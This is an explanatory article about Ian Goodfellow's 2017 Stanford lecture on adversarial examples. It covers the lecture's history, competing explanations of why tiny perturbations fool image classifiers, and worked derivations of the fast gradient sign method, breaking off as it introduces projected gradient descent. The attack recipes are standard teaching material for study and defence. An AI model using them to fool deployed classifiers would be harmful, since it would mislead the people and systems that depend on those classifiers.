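# Ian Goodfellow's 2017 Stanford lecture on adversarial examples and adversarial training

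## The lecture, its background and its later use in teaching

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, often through a change so slight that people barely notice it. Slides from the University of Toronto show the best-known case, in which an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. After a faint pattern is added, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99% confidence, though people still see a panda. Adversarial training defends against this by training the model on such altered inputs together with their correct labels.

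On 30 May 2017 Ian Goodfellow, then at the AI research group Google Brain, gave a guest lecture on adversarial examples and adversarial training to CS231n, Stanford University's course on computer vision with neural networks. The recording runs for 81 minutes and 46 seconds, and the deck has 43 slides. The overview slide lists five questions: what adversarial examples are, why they happen, how an attacker can use them to compromise machine-learning systems, what the defences are, and how adversarial examples can improve a model even when nobody is attacking it. Goodfellow takes up the fifth question at the end of the talk, where the slides turn from security to text classification and engineering design.

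The published video of the lecture is titled "Lecture 16", but Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* (2017) lists Goodfellow's session without a number, as an "invited talk" like the one Song Han gave five days earlier on efficient hardware. The numbered lectures stop at 14 before the two guest talks and resume at 16 on 1 June, with student talks and conclusions. Goodfellow's session is the sixteenth if both guest talks are counted, which is probably how the video got its title. "CS231n lecture 16" can therefore mean either of two sessions in 2017, and in Stanford's *Schedule* for 2025 it means Ranjay Krishna's lecture on vision and language.

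The students were near the end of a ten-week course. They had covered linear classifiers, loss functions and backpropagation in April, and adversarial examples briefly in Lecture 12 on 16 May. Viewers new to the subject would benefit from watching Lectures 2 to 4 first.

Goodfellow earned two degrees at Stanford before doing a doctorate under Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. The biography printed with his 2016 workshop talk, which had the same title as the lecture, credits him with inventing generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. The shared word "adversarial" misleads people, but this lecture is about adversarial examples and adversarial training, not those networks, which CS231n taught in Lecture 13.

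### Earlier versions of the talk

By May 2017 Goodfellow had been giving versions of this talk for almost two years. He gave one in Montreal in August 2015. On 5 October 2016, while at OpenAI, he presented *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) to a Berkeley class, using slides already close to the Stanford ones. He gave a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference NIPS later that year, and spoke to Stanford's security seminar on 17 January 2017. In the seminar abstract he described adversarial training as only "partially effective", but added that it can also improve a model's performance on ordinary data.

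The 2017 slides include material that is not in the Berkeley deck. On one slide, Goodfellow estimates how many independent directions around an image lead to errors. On another, he cites Huang and colleagues (2017), who fooled reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and reward. He also added a result from Liu and colleagues (2016), who found that an input that fools several models at once is much more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen. The 2017 slides leave out a Berkeley slide on hypothetical attacks against self-driving cars, including an object that the car's software would mistake for open road.

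The older deck is still useful for its first pages, where Goodfellow lists the nine papers behind the talk and marks two as not his own work. The nine papers range from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) to *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), and readers can check them when a slide is too brief to settle a claim.

### The lecture's own timeline

Goodfellow's history of the field has four entries. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues fooled a spam filter. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues fooled neural networks with what they called evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. The same year, Szegedy and colleagues fooled classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with changes that people could not see. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published a method described on the slide as a "cheap,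 closed form attack". It uses a formula to produce the altered image in one step, whereas Szegedy's team had needed a search.

Spam filters were under attack in 2004, but the subject took off only a decade later. According to Chadha's (2020) English notes on the lecture, in *What are adversarial examples?*, Goodfellow's explanation is that before 2013 nobody was surprised when a computer made a mistake. Neural networks then matched people at certain tasks, such as recognising objects and faces, reading addresses and solving CAPTCHAs, and the mistakes that remained began to need explaining.

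Chadha also recorded how adversarial examples were discovered. Szegedy wanted to understand how a working network recognised things, so he took an image of one object and used the network's gradient to alter it gradually until the network classified it as something else. The image still looked almost the same to a human, and someone seeing this for the first time would suspect a bug in the code.

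The lecture's history of adversarial examples is selective, with only four entries, the last of them Goodfellow's own paper, and none between 2004 and 2013. It does show that the problem is older than deep learning, and that the new element in 2013 was the combination of a very accurate model and an invisible change to its input.

### The basic terms, with one small classifier

The course's home page had a network small enough to reason about, which sorts images from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. It has 17 layers and about 7,000 parameters, or weights (Stanford, 2017). Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, written x.

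The network turns those numbers into ten class scores, one each for cat, dog, ship and so on. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The probability of cat is then e³ / (e³ + e² + 8), or about 0.57, and that of dog is about 0.21.

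The loss, J, measures how badly the network did on that image. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, here −ln 0.57, or about 0.57. If dog scored 3 and cat scored 2 instead of the reverse, the loss would rise to about 1.57 and the network would label the image "dog".

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights while the image stays fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the weights. This gradient is a list of about 7,000 numbers, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

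An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of J with respect to the input. This gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, and the same backpropagation code computes it with little extra computation. Moving the image along this gradient raises the loss on "cat" without aiming for any particular wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "ship", the attacker computes the loss as though "ship" were the correct label and moves the image to lower it. *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a set of slides for a course on trustworthy AI, uses the usual names for these methods, calling the first an untargeted attack and the second a targeted attack.

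The change added to the image is the perturbation, η, and the altered image is x + η. The lecture uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The max norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two perturbations with the same L2 norm can have very different max norms. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 of them change by 0.01, the max norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 0.01 × √3072, about 0.55. Changing only one value, by 0.55, gives the same L2 norm but a max norm 55 times as large.

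Goodfellow used one slide to warn against relying too heavily on the L2 norm. It shows three perturbations, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. The first changes the image into a real example of another class, the second is random and leaves the class unchanged, and the third produces a meaningless image that belongs to no class. A perturbation can count as fooling the model only if it leaves the true class unchanged. According to Chadha's notes, Goodfellow therefore limited his attacks by the max norm. The limit on the change to any one value is called ε (epsilon).

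Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the input gradient directly, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Hiding the weights protects a model less than it might seem to. Levine (2021) explained to a Berkeley class in *Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can estimate the gradient by sending in many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. The attacker can also build a separate model, attack that one, and rely on transfer, which is the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

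### Use in teaching

The number of people who have watched the recording is hard to determine. A video mirror listed 211,000 plays for *lecture 16* about seven years after publication, but this figure is second-hand and may differ from the original channel's.

Two viewers published study notes on the lecture. Chadha's are in English and include remarks that are not on the slides, such as the story that someone uploaded a perturbed image to Facebook and fooled its systems. They need some care, because Chadha dates the idea that overfitting causes adversarial examples to 2016, two years after the paper in which Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a different cause. The notes by johnnyasd12, in *Lecture 16*, are in Chinese and have time stamps. The time stamps make a serviceable index to the video when matched to the order of the slides.

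| Time in the recording | Matter on the slide |
|---|---|
| about 22 min | Chart of a network's nearly linear responses |
| 23:40 | Three perturbations with equal L2 norm |
| about 29 min | Maps of a classifier's decisions around test images |
| 31:52 | The same kind of map for random noise |
| about 34 min | Estimate of the number of adversarial directions |
| about 50 min | Attack on a model with unknown weights |
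| 64:40 | Training on adversarial examples |

The note-taker wrote next to the chart at minute 22 that they had not understood it, so a teacher might plan to pause there. The last row shows that adversarial training comes up with only about 17 minutes left, which is surprising given the lecture's title.

Several university courses have reused the slides and credited Goodfellow for them. The closest copy is Arulraj's *Adversarial Training* (2019), made for a Georgia Tech course on data analytics. Its credit line cites a lecture by Goodfellow at Google Brain and does not mention CS231n, but the deck includes the slides that were new in 2017. At Berkeley, Goodfellow had shown two sketches in a row, headed "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting" and "Adversarial Examples from Excessive Linearity". He believes the second explanation, which is the lecture's main claim. Arulraj's deck mistakenly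 gives both sketches the first heading, which could confuse students.

Levine's lecture for the Berkeley course CS182 is more of a reworking of Goodfellow's. He credited Goodfellow (2017) on the slides about causes, and borrowed Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it, to illustrate how a model can get right answers for the wrong reasons. He turned Goodfellow's argument against overfitting as the cause of adversarial examples into predictions that students can check. If overfitting were the cause, different models should have very different adversarial examples, simple linear models should be safe, and the boundary between classes should be highly curved near the altered images. Levine told the class that the evidence goes against all three. He also added work from after Goodfellow's lecture, including altered road signs and a 2018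 experiment on people who saw images only briefly.

Later teaching drew on the material second-hand. Guerzhoy taught a shortened version in the University of Toronto's course ECE324 (*Generalization and Adversarial Examples*, 2023) and credited both Levine and Goodfellow. The 2025 slides *Adversarial Robustness* repeat a list of facts from Levine's deck nearly word for word, with pigs in place of gibbons, and cite that deck. Goodfellow's lecture influenced these slides only indirectly, if at all.

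Other decks resemble Goodfellow's but don't clearly draw on it. A 2019 deck from the University of Washington uses the four-entry timeline, in almost the same words, to introduce generative adversarial networks. The timeline slide has no credit, and Goodfellow had shown the same timeline at Berkeley in 2016, so the wording doesn't establish that the Stanford lecture was the source. The evidence is weaker still for a 2018 deck from the University of Toronto. Much of its list of "failed defenses" matches Goodfellow's, but it includes adding adversarial noise during training, which is close to the one defence he recommended.

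Volunteers in Korea subtitled the 2017 CS231n videos, but almost certainly not Goodfellow's lecture. SourcePulse's *CS231N_17_KOR_SUB*, a summary of the project, lists Lectures 1 to 14 as done and two guest lectures as untranslated, and the course had exactly two guests that year. A Korean university course on KOCW, a site for open course materials, has students watch lectures before class and offers CS231n as one of the choices, but it doesn't name Goodfellow's session.

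CS231n no longer has a separate session on adversarial examples. In the 2025 schedule they are one topic in Lecture 9, alongside feature visualisation, DeepDream and style transfer, the same topics they were grouped with in Lecture 12 in 2017. The 2025 lecture also covers object detection and image segmentation. Swarthmore's fall 2026 course on security and machine learning has a class on gradient-based attacks and defences in its second week. The assigned reading for that class is Goodfellow's 2014 paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, not the recording of his lecture.

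## Why small changes fool a classifier

Goodfellow first suspected overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of its training data along with the real pattern. Where there is no training data, a flexible model can place the boundaries between classes almost arbitrarily, and some may pass close to ordinary images. If so, adversarial examples arise by chance, and different models should have different ones.

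The slides only sketch this step, so viewers' notes are the best record of what Goodfellow said about it. According to johnnyasd12's notes, experiments contradicted the idea that overfitting was the cause. Different models misclassified the same adversarial example and even gave it the same wrong class. Researchers also took the difference between an image and its adversarial version and added it to other clean images, which the models then misclassified. Random errors would not be this consistent, so Goodfellow concluded that the fault was systematic and looked more like underfitting, in which a model is too simple for its task.

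*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group, gives a different reason to doubt overfitting. The networks did well on new images from the same source, so they weren't overfitting in any obvious sense. The slides also reproduce two results from Szegedy's team. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.063 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut a digit classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%. The larger change did less harm, so the direction of a change must matter as well as its size.

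### Linear in the inputs but not in the weights

Goodfellow proposed instead that networks are too linear. A linear function multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a given change to an input shifts the output by the same amount whatever the input's starting value. In the lecture, he lists four common components that are close to linear, although people usually think of deep networks as highly nonlinear. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so its graph also consists of straight pieces. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and engineers tune networks to stay on its nearly straight middle part because the gradient almost vanishes at the flat ends. An LSTM, a component for sequences such as text, updates its memory largely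 by addition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that this near-linearity is deliberate, since it makes networks easier to train.

According to both sets of viewers' notes, a network's output is close to linear in its inputs but not in its weights. For example, a network with one input x and two weights, u and v, might output v × max(0, u × x). If u is 2 and v is 3, the output is 6x for every positive x, which is a straight line. If x is instead fixed at 1, the output is u × v for positive weights, so doubling both weights quadruples it. A deep network multiplies the weights of many layers together in this way, which makes training hard. An attacker searches over inputs instead, which is a much easier problem.

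### How the changes add up

The argument starts with a model that is exactly linear. Its score for an image x is w·x, the sum of every input value times its weight. After the attacker adds a perturbation η, the score is w·x + w·η, so only the second term matters. The attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which gives η = ε sign(w). Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and a mean weight size of m, the total is

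w·η = εmn.

(The paper prints η = sign(w) at this point. The missing ε is a slip, because the result in the next sentence includes it.)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. The panda example used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. If the mean weight size is 0.01, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, this shift multiplies the odds by about 36,000, so odds of 1,000 to 1 against the wrong class become 36 to 1 in its favour.

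Suppose the attacker chose the signs by tossing a coin instead. Most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be εm√n, which is about 0.03 if all the weights have size 0.01. The random perturbation has the same max norm and L2 norm as the original one, but the original moves the score 388 times as far as the random one typically does. The original perturbation has less effect when there are fewer inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it shifts the score by only about 0.2 with the same ε and weight size.

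Goodfellow and his co-authors compare the effect to an accidental form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something else, such as a picture. A linear model responds to the signal that best aligns with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

### The lecture's evidence

Real networks are not exactly linear, so Goodfellow had to show that they come close enough. In the chart at minute 22, the horizontal axis gives the distance an image has moved in a straight line along one attack direction, and each curve is the score of one class before the softmax. Goodfellow's article on common misconceptions, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, includes a similar chart for a photograph of a car, running from minus ten to plus ten times the perturbation. The scores follow nearly straight lines far from the photograph. The 2014 paper's version starts from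 a handwritten 4, and the wrong answers persist across a wide range of ε and become more extreme as ε grows.

This counts against an earlier view from Szegedy's team, in which adversarial examples are always close to ordinary images but occupy vanishingly small regions, like the rational numbers among the reals. Johnnyasd12's notes repeat that comparison beside the decision maps as if the maps supported it. The 2014 paper rejects the comparison, so anyone teaching from the notes should correct it.

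The maps shown at about 29 minutes have one square for each CIFAR-10 test image, with the original image at the centre. White marks the correct class and other colours mark wrong ones. The image changes along the attack direction towards the right, and along a random perpendicular direction vertically. The classifier mislabels the right-hand side of the squares, and johnnyasd12 recorded that Goodfellow took this to mean every real image lies near a roughly straight boundary. When the maps show random noise instead, nearly all the images stay correctly classified, apart from one in the third row and third column. Adding noise to an adversarial example doesn't restore the correct classification either, because the noise on average has no component along the gradient.

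Goodfellow also estimated that the adversarial region around an image extends in about 25 independent directions, few enough for random noise to miss. Two models' regions are more likely to overlap when they have more of these directions. But each map shows only a flat slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a boundary that is straight in one slice may be complicated elsewhere.

Goodfellow also claims in the lecture that models are "wrong almost everywhere", meaning that they behave sensibly only on the small fraction of possible inputs that resemble the training data. To test this, he and his colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to digit classifiers and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network erred on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, erred on 59.8%.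 On CIFAR-10, a maxout network confidently labelled noise 93.4% of the time, and about half of its false positives were "frog".

A radial basis function (RBF) network made no errors on the noise. It stores a central point for each class, and its confidence falls exponentially with the squared distance from that point, whereas a linear score grows without limit in one direction. Under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, the RBF network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, against 79.3% for softmax regression. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, so "resistance" here means that it was unsure when it was wrong. It was also less sure of clean digits, at 60.6%.

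RBF networks generalise poorly and are hard to train, so they have not replaced ordinary ones. The 2014 paper reports experiments with deeper versions, in which every network with enough curvature to resist attack did badly even on its training set. According to Chadha's notes, *What are adversarial examples?*, the gradients shrink to zero in almost every layer, and Goodfellow hoped that better optimisation methods would make such networks practical.

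The transfer of adversarial examples between models also gives some support to the linear explanation. When softmax regression and a maxout network both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes this as a sign that the deep network resembles a linear one, but says that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

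Goodfellow used the horse Clever Hans to explain how a model can be accurate yet easily fooled. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, stopping when the people around him unconsciously signalled that he had reached the right number. More sums from the same people would only have improved his record, so it would take a test that separated their signals from the right answer to show that he wasn't doing arithmetic. Similarly, a model can do well on a test set drawn from the same source as its training set by relying on the wrong cues, and an adversarial example fakes those cues. The comparison fits any explanation in which models rely on the wrong cues, so it isn't evidence for linearity in particular.

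### Objections to linearity

The charts show near-linearity over long distances, but the network is less regular at small scales. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many separate linear pieces, more densely than a path in a random direction. The paper calls this a falsification of the linear explanation. It does rule out the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial version share one linear piece. But the network's output can still change almost linearly along a path that crosses many pieces, if the slope changes little between them, and the density of crossings doesn't measure that. The success of repeated small steps is harder to reconcile with linearity, because one step would do as well as many if the loss were linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial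 examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, observe that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, which suggests that local curvature matters.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed this derivation. The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but so does the original score w·x, so their ratio stays constant as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the larger one was no easier to fool despite having fifty times as many inputs. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

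They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, and the image then belongs to the other class. So a linear model with 10,000 inputs can be safe, and the lecture's argument gives no way to predict which problems will be safe.

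A weakness of the enlargement test is that interpolated pixels add almost no new information. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. Across a range of networks, including ones built for robustness, the smallest distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell as resolution rose. The lecture was therefore right that more inputs make deep networks easier to fool. The formula alone doesn't explain why, since it applies to one fixed set of weights and doesn't show how training changes them as n grows.

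Geometry alone can't yet explain why small changes fool a classifier either. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions if each class is spread smoothly enough through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes don't meet this condition, because the share of the space they occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution increases. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

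Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the data resemble a nearly flat sheet with the classifier's boundary cutting through it. The boundary can tilt until it almost lies along the sheet and still separate the same images, but a short step off the sheet then crosses it. In one of their calculations, where the data vary a million times less in the tilt direction than in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. If they are right, the strongest adversarial examples come from overfitting, and more regularisation, which penalises large weights, will weaken them. Their linear classifiers behaved that way. Goodfellow reported that weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, had failed in his own tests, so regularisation may not work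 as well for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function that maps an image to a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small permitted perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as an ear or a tail.

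In their best-known experiment, they changed each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as a different class, then labelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet subset accuracy |
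|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because every dog there might be labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to misclassify real dogs. The network can only have reached 43.7% by learning something from the perturbations that also applies to real images. If the perturbations were just a quirk of one model's arithmetic, another model could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

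In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a version of the training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had good accuracy under attack. Only the data had changed and the network's components were as linear as before, so near-linearity can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. If networks are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features, adversarial examples should also transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features. Architectures that learned more from the mislabelled set were in fact easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

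The authors concede that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite some that exploit no useful feature, and a new network learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) develops this objection, calling such examples "adversarial bugs" and using them to explain why networks trained on cleaned data remain less robust than adversarially trained ones.

### Superposition

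A network layer can store more features than it has units, which is called superposition. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, and their overlaps with the target feature add up, as small pixel changes do in the εmn sum. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 0.5.

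Gorton and Lewis trained small models to represent 100 features with 20 units and varied the amount of superposition. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, apart from one dip, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Images altered by iterative attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did, and robust versions of the network were easier to decompose into separate features. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so how much it contributes to vulnerability there is unknown.

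Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue more modestly, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In their artificial task, the pattern of overlaps predicted the attacks almost exactly. Transfer of attacks between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' overlap patterns became alike. When the network had enough dimensions for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, the link depended on the number of dimensions. With ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual attacks was 0.89 in two dimensions but only 0.16 in ten. Ordinary networks have far more than ten dimensions, although strong regularisation can leave many of them unused.

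Salvatore and colleagues tested the lecture's claim that models are wrong almost everywhere. They sampled the inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimated how many dimensions that set fills. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while the real images of a class fill about 20 at most. The set for "cat" is so large that every photograph of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets. Near-linearity would produce such large sets, since a linear score stays high under any change that doesn't oppose its weights. But the link between robustness and set size is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why training produces such large sets.

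### Trees, neighbours and what the accounts share

According to *What are adversarial examples?*, Goodfellow named decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers in the lecture as vulnerable models, alongside logistic regression. The first two aren't linear, at least on the surface.

Nearest neighbour fits his argument quite well. It gives an image x the label of the closest training image. To choose between training images a and b, it compares their squared distances from x. Subtracting one distance from the other cancels the squared terms in x and leaves a linear function of x with weights proportional to b − a, so many small changes can add up just as before.

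The linear explanation doesn't apply to decision trees. At each branch, a tree compares one input value with a threshold, and its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold. Small changes don't add up across thousands of pixels, so a tree fails because an image happens to lie near a threshold that matters. Linearity is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, and Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images show that it isn't sufficient either. Those images are direct evidence against the 2014 claim by Goodfellow and his co-authors that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. They also called linearity the primary cause in neural networks, and the tree example doesn't refute that. Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples either, because a two-class logistic regression is easy to fool even though it has no hidden layer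 in which to store features.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, and a network may store them in overlapping directions, with decision boundaries that tilt towards them. Because the network is nearly linear, thousands of tiny pixel changes can combine to affect those features. Stevinson and colleagues describe their work as a refinement of Goodfellow's. In their account, linearity lets an attacker find the sensitive directions by following the gradient, and the overlaps determine which directions those are.

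The explanations disagree more about remedies. Goodfellow's suggests making networks less linear, while that of Ilyas and colleagues suggests training that discourages non-robust features. The sharpest conflict is over regularisation. Tanay and Griffin found that more of it made linear classifiers harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation, pushed a deep network's features into fewer dimensions and made the overlaps between them a better guide to attacks. Both findings could be right, because Stevinson and colleagues' result concerns how predictable the attacks were, not how often they succeeded.

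## How to make an adversarial example

In the lecture, Goodfellow first limits the size of the perturbation so that, as johnnyasd12 noted, the image keeps its true class.

### Choosing the size limit

On the slide comparing three perturbations with an L2 norm of 3.96, Goodfellow adds, "This is actually small. We typically use 7!" The 7 matches his usual limit for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If all 784 pixels change by ε = 0.25, the L2 norm is 0.25 × √784 = 0.25 × 28 = 7.

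An attacker could reach the same L2 norm by changing 49 pixels from blank to full ink, since √49 is also 7. That could add a stroke to a digit and change its class. A max-norm limit of ε = 0.25 prevents this, because a blank pixel can rise only to 0.25 and a fully inked one can fall only to 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the limit because each MNIST pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits easily.

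The right limit depends on the data. A change of 0.25 would be about 64 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary photograph, which is very visible. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used at most 16 levels in most of their tests. The 2014 paper's limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, but its pixel values were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that ε isn't directly comparable with values used on other pixel scales.

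The max norm also excludes some harmless changes. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of notes for an MIT course, mentions small rotations and shifts, which don't change the class but can change individual pixels a great deal.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The attacker wants the permitted perturbation η that raises the loss J the most. Finding it exactly is hard for a deep network, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss near the image x as if it were linear. This is a first-order Taylor approximation:

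J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. J(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·η as large as possible. This is the same problem as attacking a linear model, with the gradient g in place of the weights, so the solution is

η = ε sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, gives a small example in which a gradient of (1.2, −2.8, 0, 2.3) produces the changes (ε, −ε, 0, ε). For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient with the desired wrong label and subtracts ε sign(g) instead. Attackers also clip any value that leaves the valid range, such as 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

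A logistic model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. The model has weights w = (2, −3, 1) and no bias term. It computes the probability of class 1 as 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where the score is w·x. The input is x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), its true class is 1, and ε is 0.1.

The score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which gives class 1 a probability p of 0.60. For this model the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)w, or about (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40). Its signs are (−, +, −), so the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1.

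| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Score | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The model now chooses the wrong class. The linear approximation predicted a loss of 0.75, slightly too low because the true loss curves upwards. The attack is still the best possible, because the loss rises whenever the score falls, and no permitted change can lower the score by more than 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. The same method isn't guaranteed to find the best attack on a deep network.

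The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues gives these results for FGSM:

| Data and model | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax regression | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, twelve maxout networks voting together | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
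| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits. Johnnyasd12's notes give a success rate of 99% against ordinary neural networks, but in the paper only the two linear models reach that figure. The deep networks misclassified somewhat fewer adversarial examples, though with more confidence.

### Repeated steps: projected gradient descent

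On ImageNet photographs, FGSM soon stops improving as ε grows. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. A change of 2 brightness levels (ε = 2) halved its accuracy, but larger changes had little further effect until ε passed 32. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32. If the loss were linear, it would rise sixteen times as much at ε = 32 as at ε = 2.

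FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step, so it can miss errors close to the original image. Suppose a model has one input and makes errors only when that input is raised by between 0.02 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises it by 0.1 and overshoots the errors. An attacker who takes steps of 0.02 and recomputes the gradient each time would find them. A failed FGSM attack therefore shows only that the model classified one altered input correctly, not that it is robust.

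Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small steps. At each one the attacker computes a new gradient g at the current image x_t, moves by a small amount α, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image x:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α sign(g), x − ε, x + ε).

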